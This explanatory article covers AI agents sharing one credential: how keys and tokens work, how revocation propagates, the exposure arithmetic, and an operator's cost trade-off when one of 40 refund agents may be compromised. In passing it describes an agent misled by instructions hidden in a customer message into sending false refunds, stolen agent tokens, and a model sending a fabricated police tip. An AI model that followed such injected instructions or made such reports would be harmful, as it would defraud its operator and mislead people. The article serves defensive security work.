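# Shared Credentials among AI Agents: Revocation, Attribution and Per-Instance Identity

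## What AI agents share when they share a credential

An AI agent is software in which a language model decides on actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or refunding a payment, and carries them out in other systems. Before another system acts on the agent's request, it checks a credential, a secret or key that a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. Many organisations let several agents use the same credential, so the receiving system cannot use it to tell them apart. Sharing is convenient while every agent works as intended, but if an attacker takes control of one, the organisation may be unable to stop it without stopping the others, and its logs may not show which agent did what.

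Both problems predate AI. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write that security staff have warned people against sharing credentials since passwords first appeared. But the number of programs that hold credentials has grown. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 software identities for every human identity.

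### Credentials, keys and tokens

An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and answers for it. The relying service is the system that accepts a credential and acts on the request that comes with it. The issuer creates credentials and vouches for them. Sometimes one company is both issuer and relying service, as when a payments service issues its own keys.

Checking a credential can establish who is calling (authentication) and, separately, what the caller may do (authorization). In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) treats the service's decision as one of authorization. The service must decide whether this agent may perform this action, for this person or organisation, at this time, and authentication supplies the identities. When an agent works for a person, South wants the service to authenticate both the agent's software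 and the person, and to capture what the person meant to delegate. Everyday credentials often do much less than this. For example, a door key works for anyone who has it, and the lock doesn't record who used it.

An API key, like a door key, works for whoever holds it. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The service generates a long random string as the key, and a developer copies it into a program, which attaches it to every request. The service uses the string to find the customer's account and check what that account may do. The key identifies the account but not the program that sent the request. Fisher and Galluzzo add that API keys give broad access to a service, and that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

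A service account is an account that belongs to software rather than to a person, with its own name and permissions. Programs sign in to it with a password, a key or a certificate. Some platforms allow several keys for one account, so agents can share an account without sharing a key. Two agents with different keys to the same account can be told apart if the service logs which key each one used, but not if it logs only the account name.

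OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access without sharing a password. The application first registers with an authorization server, which acts as the issuer, and receives a client identifier. The user signs in at that server, sees the permissions the application is requesting, and approves them. The server then issues an access token, which the application attaches to its requests. Access tokens usually expire fairly soon, so the server often issues a refresh token as well, which the application can exchange for a new access token without asking the user to approve again. South notes that an agent's task can outlast its first access token, which makes refreshing necessary. A refresh token is also worth stealing, because a thief may be able to use it to get new access tokens for as long as the user's grant remains valid.

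API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds a copy. Proof of possession removes that weakness by tying the token to a key. The agent generates a public and private key pair and keeps the private key to itself, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The agent signs a short statement with the private key for each request. The relying service verifies the signature and checks that the public key matches the fingerprint, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. NIST recommends one such protocol, DPoP, against token theft. Proof of possession does not prevent sharing, however, because a developer can copy the private key to 40 agents. All 40 can then sign, and the relying service cannot tell them apart by the signature.

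### Model, configuration, instance and authority

The question "Which agent did this?" is ambiguous because people use "agent" for several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four of them and warn that confusing them leads to the wrong remedy.

The model is the trained artefact: its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training produced. Two companies that deploy the same weights have the same model, however differently they use it. An agent configuration is a model together with its instructions, tools and permissions. Operators change configurations often, and a single one can have a great many copies running at once; Otsuka and colleagues speak of thousands. Each running copy is an agent instance. It exists on a particular machine for a particular stretch of time, perhaps only for one task. (Otsuka and colleagues reserve "agent" for the configuration and use "workload"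 for the running copy.)

Delegated authority is permission from a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. It can attach to a model, a configuration or an instance. For example, an employee who lets an agent read her calendar has delegated authority to it, and the same agent may hold another employee's permission an hour later.

Suppose a company's agents issue refunds through a payments service, and all of them use one API key. The service might record a refund like this:

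`14:03:22  key=pay_live_7Q  POST /refunds  amount=480.00  result=ok`

| Meaning of "agent" | In this case | What the line establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chose to issue the refund | Nothing. The company could switch models and the line would look the same. |
| Configuration | The refund instructions, tools and spending limits | Nothing directly. The operator can infer it if only one configuration has the key. |
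| Instance | The running copy that sent the request at 14:03:22 | Nothing. |
| Delegated authority | Permission to pay money out of the company's account | The company's account, but no employee or customer on whose behalf the agent acted. |

The key therefore identifies only the company under whose authority a request was made. Even the company's involvement has to be inferred, because an API key is a bearer credential and an outsider with a copy would leave the same log entry.

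More detailed logs can still fail to show which copy of an agent acted. SC Media contrasts a bare entry, in which "agent-service-account" calls an expenses API, with a better one, in which "agent-financial-processor", acting for a named user, reads the balance of a numbered account. The better entry identifies the principal and, judging by its name, the agent's configuration. But if ten copies of the financial processor are running, the entry could describe any of them.

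### Forms of sharing

In the simplest form of sharing, every agent in a fleet has a copy of the same key. ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, describes how this happens. A developer wants an agent to use a stock system, a customer database and an email service. She obtains an API key for each, writes the keys into a .env file, which holds settings that a program reads at startup, and has the agent load them. The demonstration works and the agent goes into production. Every copy of the agent that loads this file has the same keys.

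ITmedia also reports that the security company Astrix examined more than 5,200 servers built for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Of these, 53% relied on long-lived static credentials, and 79% of the API keys came straight from environment variables, which a .env file can supply. The study covers published server code and doesn't directly measure how many agents use each key, but it does show that easily copied credentials are the usual kind.

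Sometimes agents with different jobs share one service account. For example, an expenses agent and a stock agent might both sign in as "agent-service-account". The account must have the permissions for every job, so the stock agent can also approve expenses, even if nobody intended that. Copies of one configuration don't have this problem because they all need the same permissions.

An agent can also work under a person's login. The crudest way is to give the agent a password. Fisher and Galluzzo describe a developer running an agent on her own computer under her own user account, which lets the agent do whatever she can. A third way is through office software. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) summarises data that Nudge Security, a security vendor, collected from its customers' systems. Some platforms gave an agent its own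 account, but often the agent used the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built it, or a connection shared by a whole team. An agent using a sales manager's grant or key can reach whatever the manager can, and the logs record its actions as the manager's. The agent may keep that access after the manager moves to another job.

With a single agent, a person and a program share the credential. Agents share it with each other once the employee builds a second one on the same grant. This is fairly likely, since among organisations in Nudge Security's data that had any agents, the median had seven. South calls the general practice impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the agent proves what the user has allowed it to do while remaining identifiable as separate from the user.

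Sharing is hardest to notice when all running copies of an agent use one application identity. A developer registers "refund-agent" once with an authorization server, and every copy signs in under that client identifier. Each copy may well receive its own access token, but all the tokens identify the same client, so a relying service that logs only the client name records every copy as the same caller. If the issuer recorded which copy received which token, someone could later match a token to a copy, which isn't possible when the copies share an API key.

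These arrangements can also be combined. If a fleet of identical agents runs on one employee's OAuth grant, the logs don't show which agent took an action, or whether the employee took it instead.

### Why teams share

According to NIST, teams give agents long-lived keys because this is often the fastest way to get a first version running. Doing it properly takes longer. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 43% of organisations spent between one and ten days of engineering work on authentication and credential handling for a typical agent. Copies of one configuration can reuse the same set-up, but a team has to do this work once before anything runs, whereas pasting in an existing key takes a minute.

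Agents sometimes share a key because the relying service leaves little choice. Some services issue one key per customer account, or make an administrator create each additional key by hand, which is unworkable for agents that start and finish within minutes. Cost is another reason, since a shared key puts all usage on one bill, under one usage allowance and one volume discount. Where software vendors charge per named user, giving each agent its own account would require a separate licence for each.

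A team must know what agents it has before it can give each one a credential. Postman, which sells a platform for building and managing APIs, surveyed developers, architects and executives in 2026. Fewer than a quarter of their organisations kept a list of the agents they ran, and 9% had a process for retiring an agent, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026).

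Sharing a credential is reasonable when the copies using it are interchangeable. Engineers have long run many identical copies of a web server on one database password, and for most purposes it made no difference which copy sent a query, because they all ran the same code and did the same thing with the same input. ITmedia similarly notes that static keys worked well while one developer held one key for one service and knew where it was in use. Copies of an agent are less interchangeable because each reads different emails and documents, any of which may contain text that changes what it does next. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same weights can produce different outputs even from the same input. One copy can therefore go wrong while 39 others with identical instructions work normally.

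### How common sharing is

The most widely circulated figures come from Gravitee's (2026) *State of AI Agent Security 2026* report, which puts the share relying on shared API keys at 45.6% and the share treating agents as independent identities at 21.9%. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents, so it benefits commercially from a finding that companies manage their agents badly.

The sample size for the 45.6% figure is uncertain. Gravitee's announcement mentions 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, and Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) describes a poll of that size by the research firm Opinion Matters in December 2025, with 500 respondents in the United States and 250 in Britain. But the news site Claw Times gives the report's sample as 919 executives and practitioners. The poll of 750 may be only one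 part of the report, and the 45.6% may come from another.

The wording of the 45.6% figure matters more than the sample behind it. Otsuka and colleagues cite it as though it were the share of organisations that run their agents on shared keys. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports more narrowly that 45.6% depend on shared API keys for agent-to-agent authentication, in which agents prove their identity to one another. A company could share keys for this purpose and still give each agent its own key for the payments service, or do the reverse. Both accounts are second-hand, but the narrower one is more specific, so it would be rash to quote the figure as the share of companies whose agents use one key for outside services.

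Postman's survey is far larger, with 8,953 respondents, 43.8% of them in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 24.8% in North America, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*. The report, published in late 2026, found that 30.1% of organisations let agents use the same credentials as ordinary API clients, while 39.7% had not begun to work out credentials and identity for agents. About a third had given each agent its own identity, which is Postman's first recommendation.

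This question also does not quite measure credential sharing among agents, because an agent that uses the same credential as an ordinary script may share it with no other agent. Respondents might also have read "the same credentials" as "the same type of credential". Only 25.1% of organisations had agents in production, so the 30.1% must either include agents still in testing or be a share of some smaller group.

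Postman also compared companies by how early they design their APIs. Of those that design the API before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of those that never design it first. Help Net Security suggests that companies with more agents have more of them on shared credentials, and it repeats the researchers' caution that this is a correlation and that executives are over-represented in the first group. ITmedia, however, gives 43.2% as the proportion of the first group that runs agents in production. The two figures may happen to be the same, or one of the outlets may have misread the report.

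Two smaller surveys measured this more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance survey mentioned above drew 228 responses in January 2026. According to Help Net Security, 52% of organisations said their agents used an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% an identity of the agent's own and 31% a human's. These figures add up to 162%, so many organisations must use more than one kind of identity. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* names the sponsor as Aembit, another company that sells access management for software. The news outlet VentureBeat asked 107 enterprises whether their agents shared credentials or each had their own. In the version that Startup Kit Arabic reproduces, 74 of the 107, or 69%, had at least some agents that shared credentials, and 32% gave every agent its own identity. Even with a random sample of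 that size, the 69% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

Estimates of sharing thus run from three organisations in ten to seven in ten, probably mostly because the surveys asked different questions. They agree more on separate identities. Postman, the Cloud Security Alliance and VentureBeat all find that roughly a third of organisations give each agent its own, and only Gravitee's figure is lower. But respondents who say "each agent" has an identity are quite likely thinking of configurations, not running copies. A company with 40 copies of its refund agent running under one identity could truthfully answer yes. If respondents are counting configurations, fewer than a third of organisations can tell one running copy from another.

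### Forty agents and one key

Such a company might run 40 agent instances from one refund configuration, each handling its own queue of customer messages. All 40 call an outside payments service with a single API key, which the company's developers placed in the shared settings file. The key allows refunds from the company's account, and the service logs the time, key and amount of each refund, in the form shown earlier.

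The payments service flags several refunds to a bank account that matches no customer order, and the pattern suggests that one of the 40 agents may be compromised. One agent may have followed instructions hidden in a customer's message. Someone may also have copied the key and be calling the service from outside, in which case none of the 40 agents sent the requests. Or the alarm may be false, caused by an honest agent's mistake. The log entries would look the same in all these cases. If the company cancels the key, all 40 agents lose access to the payments service, but leaving it in place allows whoever sent the refunds to send more.

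## Revocation: how a credential is made to stop working

In the refund example, the company will probably think first of revoking the key. Revocation means making a credential stop working before it expires. Many API keys have no expiry date, so they work until someone revokes them. But revoking the key doesn't stop the agent that used it or disable the agent's other credentials, and connections the agent opened earlier may stay open.

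### Other ways to stop an agent

An operator can take several other measures against a misbehaving agent, and people loosely call some of them revocation. They differ mainly in how they affect a copy of the credential that an attacker has already made.

| Measure | What the operator does | What someone with a copy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Has the issuer or the relying service refuse the credential | Nothing with that credential, once every service refuses it. A second key that the attacker created in the meantime still works. |
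| Rotation | Issues a new credential and retires the old one | Everything, until the old one stops working |
| Suspending the account | Blocks the account and all its credentials | Nothing for now. The copy works again when the suspension ends, unless someone has revoked it. |
| Narrowing permissions | Takes some rights away | Whatever the remaining rights allow |
| Stopping the process | Ends the running agent | Everything, from another machine |
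| Cutting the network | Blocks the agent's connections | Everything, from another network, unless the service accepts calls only from the company's addresses |

Rotation, which replaces a key with a new one, comes closest to revocation. In a routine rotation the service accepts both keys for a while, perhaps a day, so that programs with the old one don't fail. If the old key was stolen, the thief can keep using it until this overlap ends. Rotation also achieves little if the attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent will load the new key from the same settings file.

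Narrowing a credential's permissions prevents only some misuse, though a company may be tempted to do it when nobody is sure what has happened. If the company removed the right to make refunds but left the right to look up payments, the thief could no longer take money but could still read customers' payment records.

If a customer's message misled the agent and nobody copied the key, stopping the process is enough, unless the supervising software automatically restarts the agent with the same message still in its queue. But the company's log doesn't show whether anyone has copied the key, so the company has to revoke the key as well as stop the process.

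US government guidance also separates these measures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a voluntary guide, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies recommend building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. A Russian summary, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), lists isolating the affected systems, revoking credentials and rebuilding the compromised environment as separate steps. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want organisations to preserve as much of the agent's environment as an investigation needs. An operator who kills a process before saving its memory may destroy evidence.

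### Deleting a key and revoking a token

A static API key is the simplest credential to revoke. The service keeps a table of valid keys and looks up the key that arrives with each request. Once an administrator deletes a key from the table, the lookup finds no match and the service refuses the request. Large services check keys on many servers, which may store recent results for speed, so a deleted key can keep working on some servers for seconds or minutes.

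Only the service that issued a key can revoke it, and it normally does so at the account holder's request. This is a problem when the key leaks from someone else's systems. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, describes such a leak at OpenCode, the maker of a coding agent. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had been exposed. It said 1.4% of users were affected, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode could only warn users, who then had to cancel their keys with the providers and had no particular reason to do so before the warning arrived.

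The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised the revocation of OAuth tokens in 2013 as RFC 7009. To revoke a token, the application sends it to a special address at the authorization server and proves its identity. The server checks that it issued the token to this application, then invalidates it. The server returns the same success code if the token was already invalid or never existed, so the code doesn't prove that the request ended anyone's access.

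Whether the relying service then refuses the token depends on how it checks tokens. Some access tokens are random strings that mean nothing outside the issuer's database. To check one, the service can send it to the issuer, which replies whether it is active. If it is, the reply can also include the client's name, the permissions and the expiry time. This method is called introspection, and the IETF standardised it in 2015 as RFC 7662. If the service checks the token on every request, revocation takes effect at the next request. Many services save the reply for a short time to reduce traffic, and during that time they will accept a revoked token.

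### Signed tokens and status lists

With introspection, every request waits for the issuer, and if the issuer is down, the service can't check tokens. Many issuers therefore use self-contained tokens. The issuer writes into the token who the client is, which service it may call, what it may do and when the token expires, then signs it with a private key. The relying service has already downloaded the matching public key, so it can verify the signature, read the contents and accept the token without contacting the issuer.

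A token revoked at the issuer therefore still works at the service until it expires, unless the service also checks its status elsewhere. In an emergency the issuer can withdraw its signing key, but this invalidates every token signed with that key, including those of unrelated agents.

Digital certificates raised the same problem before OAuth existed. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. Some agents sign in with one. The authority that issues certificates can publish a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. Services download this list at intervals, so if a new one comes out once a day, a service may accept a revoked certificate for up to a day.

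With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the service instead requests the status of a single certificate and receives a signed response of good, revoked or unknown. The service may reuse that response until it expires. The service's developers must decide what it does when no response arrives. If the service refuses the certificate, a failure at the authority stops every agent. If the service accepts it, an attacker who can block OCSP traffic can keep using a revoked certificate.

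Token status lists, another IETF design, let an issuer revoke signed tokens through a published list. Each token contains the web address of a list and a position in it. The list holds one or more bits for each token, and the issuer revokes a token by changing the value at its position. With two bits per token, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended. At one bit each, a million tokens take up only 125 kilobytes before compression. A revocation still takes effect at a service only when that service downloads a new copy of the list. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Incident Response for Credential Ecosystems* warns that services refresh their copies at different times and behave inconsistently in between. An agent might lose the ability to make refunds some minutes before it loses access to customer email.

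### Pushed events and short lifetimes

The issuer can also notify services as soon as something changes, using the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. A relying service first arranges a stream of messages with the issuer and chooses the kinds of event it wants to receive. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines these events, which include a revoked session and a changed credential. When an event occurs, the issuer sends a signed message that identifies the user, device or session concerned, and the service can then close the session or require a new sign-in.

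This can cut the delay to seconds, but only at services that have set up a stream. A service's acknowledgement confirms only that the message arrived. Whether the service then closes anything depends on how its developers configured it.

Short token lifetimes make most of this machinery unnecessary. If a token lasts five minutes, the issuer can stop an agent by refusing to renew it, and the service needs no list of revoked tokens. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, Artis (2026) promotes his own design, in which tokens last five minutes by default and an agent with a longer task renews them up to a fixed limit. He also promises that revocation will reach all services in under 30 seconds, but he offers no measurement.

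Short token lifetimes make agents depend on the issuer staying available. Forty agents running around the clock with five-minute tokens need 11,520 renewals a day, and an issuer outage of more than five minutes stops them all.

### Adding up the delay

How long an attacker can use a stolen credential depends on more than the revocation mechanism. Counting from the theft, the time is a sum:

*exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate + validity left in tokens already accepted*

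Propagation is the time from the operator's command until the issuer or service has acted on it. The last term applies when the service accepts signed tokens without checking their status.

Suppose the refund agents use signed access tokens that last 15 minutes, and a thief copies a refresh token. An alarm goes off two minutes later, and the staff then take an hour to decide whether to revoke the token. That figure comes from Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, who notes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. The issuer revokes the refresh token one minute after the decision. If the thief fetched a new access token just before that, it works for another 15 minutes, so the exposure lasts 2 + 60 + 1 + 15 = 78 minutes.

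| What the thief copied, and how the service checks it | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Static API key, which the service deletes | 63 minutes |
| One signed 15-minute access token, with no refresh token | At most 15 minutes |
| Refresh token, with signed 15-minute access tokens | Up to 78 minutes |
| Refresh token, with signed 5-minute access tokens | Up to 68 minutes |
| Refresh token, with introspection at every request | 63 minutes |

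In this example, a static key stops working sooner than 15-minute tokens do if someone notices the theft. If nobody notices, the key works indefinitely, and the refresh token may too. An access token stolen without its refresh token still expires within 15 minutes. This automatic expiry is the main benefit of short lifetimes, and it is lost when the thief can renew the token.

The hour spent making the decision is far longer than any of the technical delays. Shortening token lifetimes from 15 minutes to five would save at most 10 of the 78 minutes, whereas deciding in five minutes would save 55. The agencies' guide accordingly recommends a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios in advance, with the means to enforce them automatically. An automatic rule can revoke a credential seconds after an alarm, even if the alarm is false.

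Detection can take far longer than anything in the example. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, collects delays from incidents in 2026. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, long enough for an agent to use up 6,912 consecutive 15-minute tokens. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. These incidents give an idea of how long an agent's unwanted actions can go unnoticed, although neither involved stolen tokens.

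### The figure of 21,666 agent-hours

Artis argues for short lifetimes with a much larger number. He imagines 100 agents that finish each task in two minutes, hold 15-minute tokens and run 1,000 cycles a day. By his count, this produces 21,666 agent-hours a day in which a stolen token would still work although its task had ended. Each token outlives its task by 13 minutes, so the multiplication is:

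*100 agents × 1,000 tasks × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes, or about 21,667 hours*

The arithmetic is correct, but the scenario is impossible as stated. A thousand two-minute tasks take 33.3 hours, so no agent can do them one after another in a day. An agent working nonstop could finish 720, which would make the surplus 15,600 hours. If Artis meant 1,000 tasks a day for the whole fleet, the surplus would be only 217 hours.

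He also assumes that every task gets a new token and that nobody revokes the old one. An ordinary OAuth client reuses its token until it has nearly expired. An agent doing the same could complete seven tasks on one token with one minute left unused, which would reduce the surplus for 100 busy agents to about 171 hours a day. But a token stolen during the first task would also work during the next six.

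The total also doesn't measure the harm a theft could do, because a thief with one token gains at most 13 minutes, however many other tokens exist. The number of leftover tokens matters more if they leak in bulk, for instance because a program writes them to a log. At 15,600 surplus hours a day, 650 leftover tokens are valid at any moment, and someone who could read the log as it was written could use them all. Artis is right that unused validity is a risk, but his figure overstates it even on his own assumptions.

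### Access that continues after revocation

An operator can revoke a credential and still not shut the attacker out. Suppose the company revokes the access token used to make the false refunds but not the refresh token. Under RFC 7009, a server that revokes an access token may revoke the refresh token too, but doesn't have to. The old access token stops working, but the thief can send the refresh token to the issuer and get a new access token within a second.

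The company should therefore revoke whatever the attacker can use to get more tokens. Often that is the refresh token. RFC 7009 recommends that a server revoking a refresh token also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant. An agent that signs in under its own name may have no refresh token and get each access token with a client secret, a password for the application. In that case, the company has to replace the secret. If the attacker has the employee's password, cancelling the grant isn't enough, because the attacker can sign in and approve a new one.

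Some issuers replace the refresh token at every use. If an old one reappears, they treat it as a sign of theft and cancel the whole grant. This can considerably shorten the time it takes to detect theft, but it works badly when agents share a token. If 40 agents start with the same refresh token, the second one to use it causes the issuer to cancel the grant for all 40.

A session can also stay open after its credential is revoked. Many databases check a password only when a program connects. If an administrator changes the password, an attacker who is already connected can't open a new connection with the old password, but can keep running queries over the existing one, possibly for days. The old password has stopped working under the definition, since nobody can sign in with it, but the administrator must also close the connection to end the attacker's access.

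After sign-in, a web service usually gives the browser or agent a session cookie, which is sent with each later request. The cookie is itself a bearer credential, so changing the password may leave it valid, and the service has to revoke it separately. CAEP has a session event for this purpose.

In both cases the company can check whether it has succeeded by replaying the old token, attempting a renewal and looking for open sessions on the service. If the replay and renewal fail and no sessions are open, the attacker has lost the access that came from that credential.

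### Agents that reach many services

Most agents hold credentials for several services, and an operator has to deal with all of them. This was one subject of a workshop on "AI Incident Management" that NIST held on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST published the report on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but here it means the same as "AI". A recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

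Workshop participants discussed how hard it is to contain a compromised agent that can use several tools and connected services. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, isolating the machine the agent runs on may not prevent further unauthorised activity. The report identifies credential revocation and "authorization-scoped containment" as areas that need more attention. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity had presented the second idea at the workshop. In the abstract of his talk, in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), he argues that containment has to target what an agent is authorised to do, whereas older plans isolate a segment of the network.

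Robert Saul, who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, pointed out that responders may have to choose between killing an agent mid-task and taking other measures, such as isolating a document store, while other systems depend on the task's result. An agent stopped halfway might have refunded a customer without recording the refund, and another agent might then pay the refund again.

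The report collects what participants said and doesn't test any containment methods. Its general conclusion is that older incident procedures "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI", as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans to update its main incident response guide, SP 800-61, but hasn't set a deadline.

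When an agent has several credentials, cutting off its access takes as long as the slowest revocation. Suppose the refund agent also reads email and queries a customer database. The company deletes the payments key, which takes a minute. The email token is signed and remains valid for another 15 minutes. The database connection stays open until someone closes it, and if nobody remembers that the agent had one, the attacker can keep reading customer records through it. In the article that Lebanon24 relays, BeyondTrust's expert suggests that organisations measure their readiness by how quickly they can identify every credential a given agent can use.

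## The operator's choice when one of many agents is compromised

The company with 40 refund agents can cancel its payments key within minutes, but deciding whether to do so is harder because it doesn't know which agent sent the false refunds, or whether any of them did. ATXP's *How to Revoke Agent Access Without Breaking Your Pipeline* describes a choice between two bad options, shutting down every agent or letting the compromised one continue. ATXP sells accounts that give each AI agent its own key, so it profits if operators find both options unacceptable.

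### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The relying service sees only the credential, so it can't tell the agents apart.
2. If the operator cancels the credential, every agent that uses it stops.
3. If the operator keeps the credential, the compromised agent goes on working.
4. Therefore nothing the operator can do to the credential will stop only the compromised agent.

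Most of those who make this argument sell a remedy. DataRobot, which sells software for building and running AI, applies it to agents that use an employee's key in *Your agents are using your credentials, and that is the problem*. To switch off such an agent, the employer has to replace the key, which locks out the employee and breaks every other program that relied on the old one.

Researchers with no product to sell have reached similar views. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources, excluding vendor marketing, and also finds that a service that receives a static API key can't tell the intended agent from a compromised one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, advises against running agents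 under shared credentials.

As Otsuka and colleagues point out, anyone can copy an API key indefinitely, and no cryptographic test will distinguish the copies. But a service can usually also check the network address a request came from, its timing, and the self-reported name of the calling software. In August 2025 a thief used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent made by Salesloft. Salesloft told its partners in its *Trust Center* that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses, and that they should treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect.

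If the payments service lets customers restrict a key to certain addresses, the refund company can shut out an outside thief and keep all 40 agents working. This doesn't help against an agent that a customer's message has misled, because its requests come from an allowed address. The service also can't tell the agents apart by address if all 40 run on the same machine or share the company's internet connection. So the first premise holds for a misled agent, but often fails when someone has copied the key.

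The second premise nearly always holds for new requests, but not for connections that are already open. ATXP's own emergency shutdown refuses new calls but lets those in progress finish. If the compromised agent is in the middle of a long session, the 39 honest agents can even stop before it does.

The third premise depends on the operator doing nothing else. The company could keep the key and also stop a suspect agent's process, or lower the refund limit while it investigates.

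The conclusion follows almost trivially from the premises. All the agents present the same string, so whatever the company does to that string affects all of them equally. But the conclusion covers only what the operator does to the credential, while sellers tend to present it as covering everything the operator could do. Later in the same guide, ATXP offers a third option for operators that already share a key: remove the suspect agent by hand, then replace the key during planned maintenance.

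### What each choice costs

Even if the company has only the two original options, one is usually clearly cheaper. Which one depends mostly on how likely the alarm is to be true.

Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true. *N* agents share the key, and each agent that can't work costs the company *h* dollars an hour. Replacing the key takes *R* hours, and checking the alarm takes *T* hours. A real compromise costs *L* dollars an hour. If the check confirms the compromise, the company still has to replace the key and suffers the same outage later.

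Revoking at once costs *NhR*, whether or not the alarm is true. Checking first costs nothing if the alarm is false, leaving aside the investigators' time. If it is true, the company pays for the misuse during the check and then for the outage, which comes to *LT + NhR*. The average cost of checking first is therefore *p(LT + NhR)*, and revoking at once is cheaper when

*p > NhR / (NhR + LT)*

As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 agents share the key, each idle agent costs $50 an hour, and replacing the key takes three hours. The outage then costs 40 × 50 × 3 = $6,000. If a compromise costs $2,000 an hour and the check takes six hours, misuse during the check costs $12,000. The threshold is 6,000 / (12,000 + 6,000), or one third. At a 20% probability of compromise, checking first costs $3,600 on average, less than the $6,000 outage. At 50%, it costs $9,000, so the company should revoke the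 key at once.

| Change to the invented inputs | Revoke at once if the alarm is more likely true than |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| 4 agents share the key | 5% |
| 400 agents share the key | 83% |
| The check takes one hour | 75% |
| The compromise costs $20,000 an hour | 5% |
| A lower refund limit cuts the loss to $500 an hour during the check | 67% |

The second and third rows show that the outage from revoking a shared key grows with the number of agents on it, while the damage one compromised agent does stays the same. An operator with 400 agents on one key therefore needs to be much more certain of a compromise before revoking it than if each agent had its own key, and will let more real compromises continue while it checks.

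Planning changes the threshold as well. While some staff check the alarm, others can prepare the replacement: create the new key, test it, and set up the programs that will load it. Suppose that after this preparation the outage lasts only *R′* hours. The average cost of checking first falls to *p(LT + NhR′)*, so the threshold rises to

*p > NhR / (NhR′ + LT)*

If an emergency replacement takes three hours and a planned one takes half an hour, the threshold rises from 33% to 46%. If the planned replacement causes no outage, the threshold is 50%. With losses of only $500 an hour, the threshold is 6,000 / 4,000, or 150%, so a planned replacement is cheaper even when the company is certain of the compromise.

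The threshold rises only because the quick replacement isn't available when the alarm sounds. If the company has practised enough that it can always replace the key in half an hour, revoking at once costs $1,000 and the threshold drops to 8%. Such practice seems rare, and a company that seldom replaces a key can only guess at *R*. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 92% of organisations did not replace their software credentials every 90 days.

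The model leaves out several important things. Losses may not accrue evenly. A thief who empties the account in ten minutes has done most of the damage before anyone could revoke the key, whereas one who is quietly exploring may do much more damage a week later. *h* may also overstate the cost of an outage, because a customer whose refund is three hours late still gets it. The company can only estimate *p*, probably from how often similar alarms have turned out to be real.

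The model also treats a new key as a fix, but it doesn't work if the compromised agent loads that key from the shared settings file. *R* should therefore include the time to restart every agent from a clean copy and clear the misleading message from the queue.

### Stopping only the suspect

If the company suspects a particular agent, the cheapest response is to end that agent's process. The other 39 agents keep working, and the outage costs $50 an hour instead of $2,000. But the company must have the right agent, and it may not be able to identify that agent from logs made with a shared key. Ending the process also fails if an attacker has already copied the key.

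Tests by Okta, which sells identity software, make this failure plausible. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tried to get credentials out of OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on a user's own computer and can work with many language models. The user can control the agent by messaging it on Telegram, a chat service.

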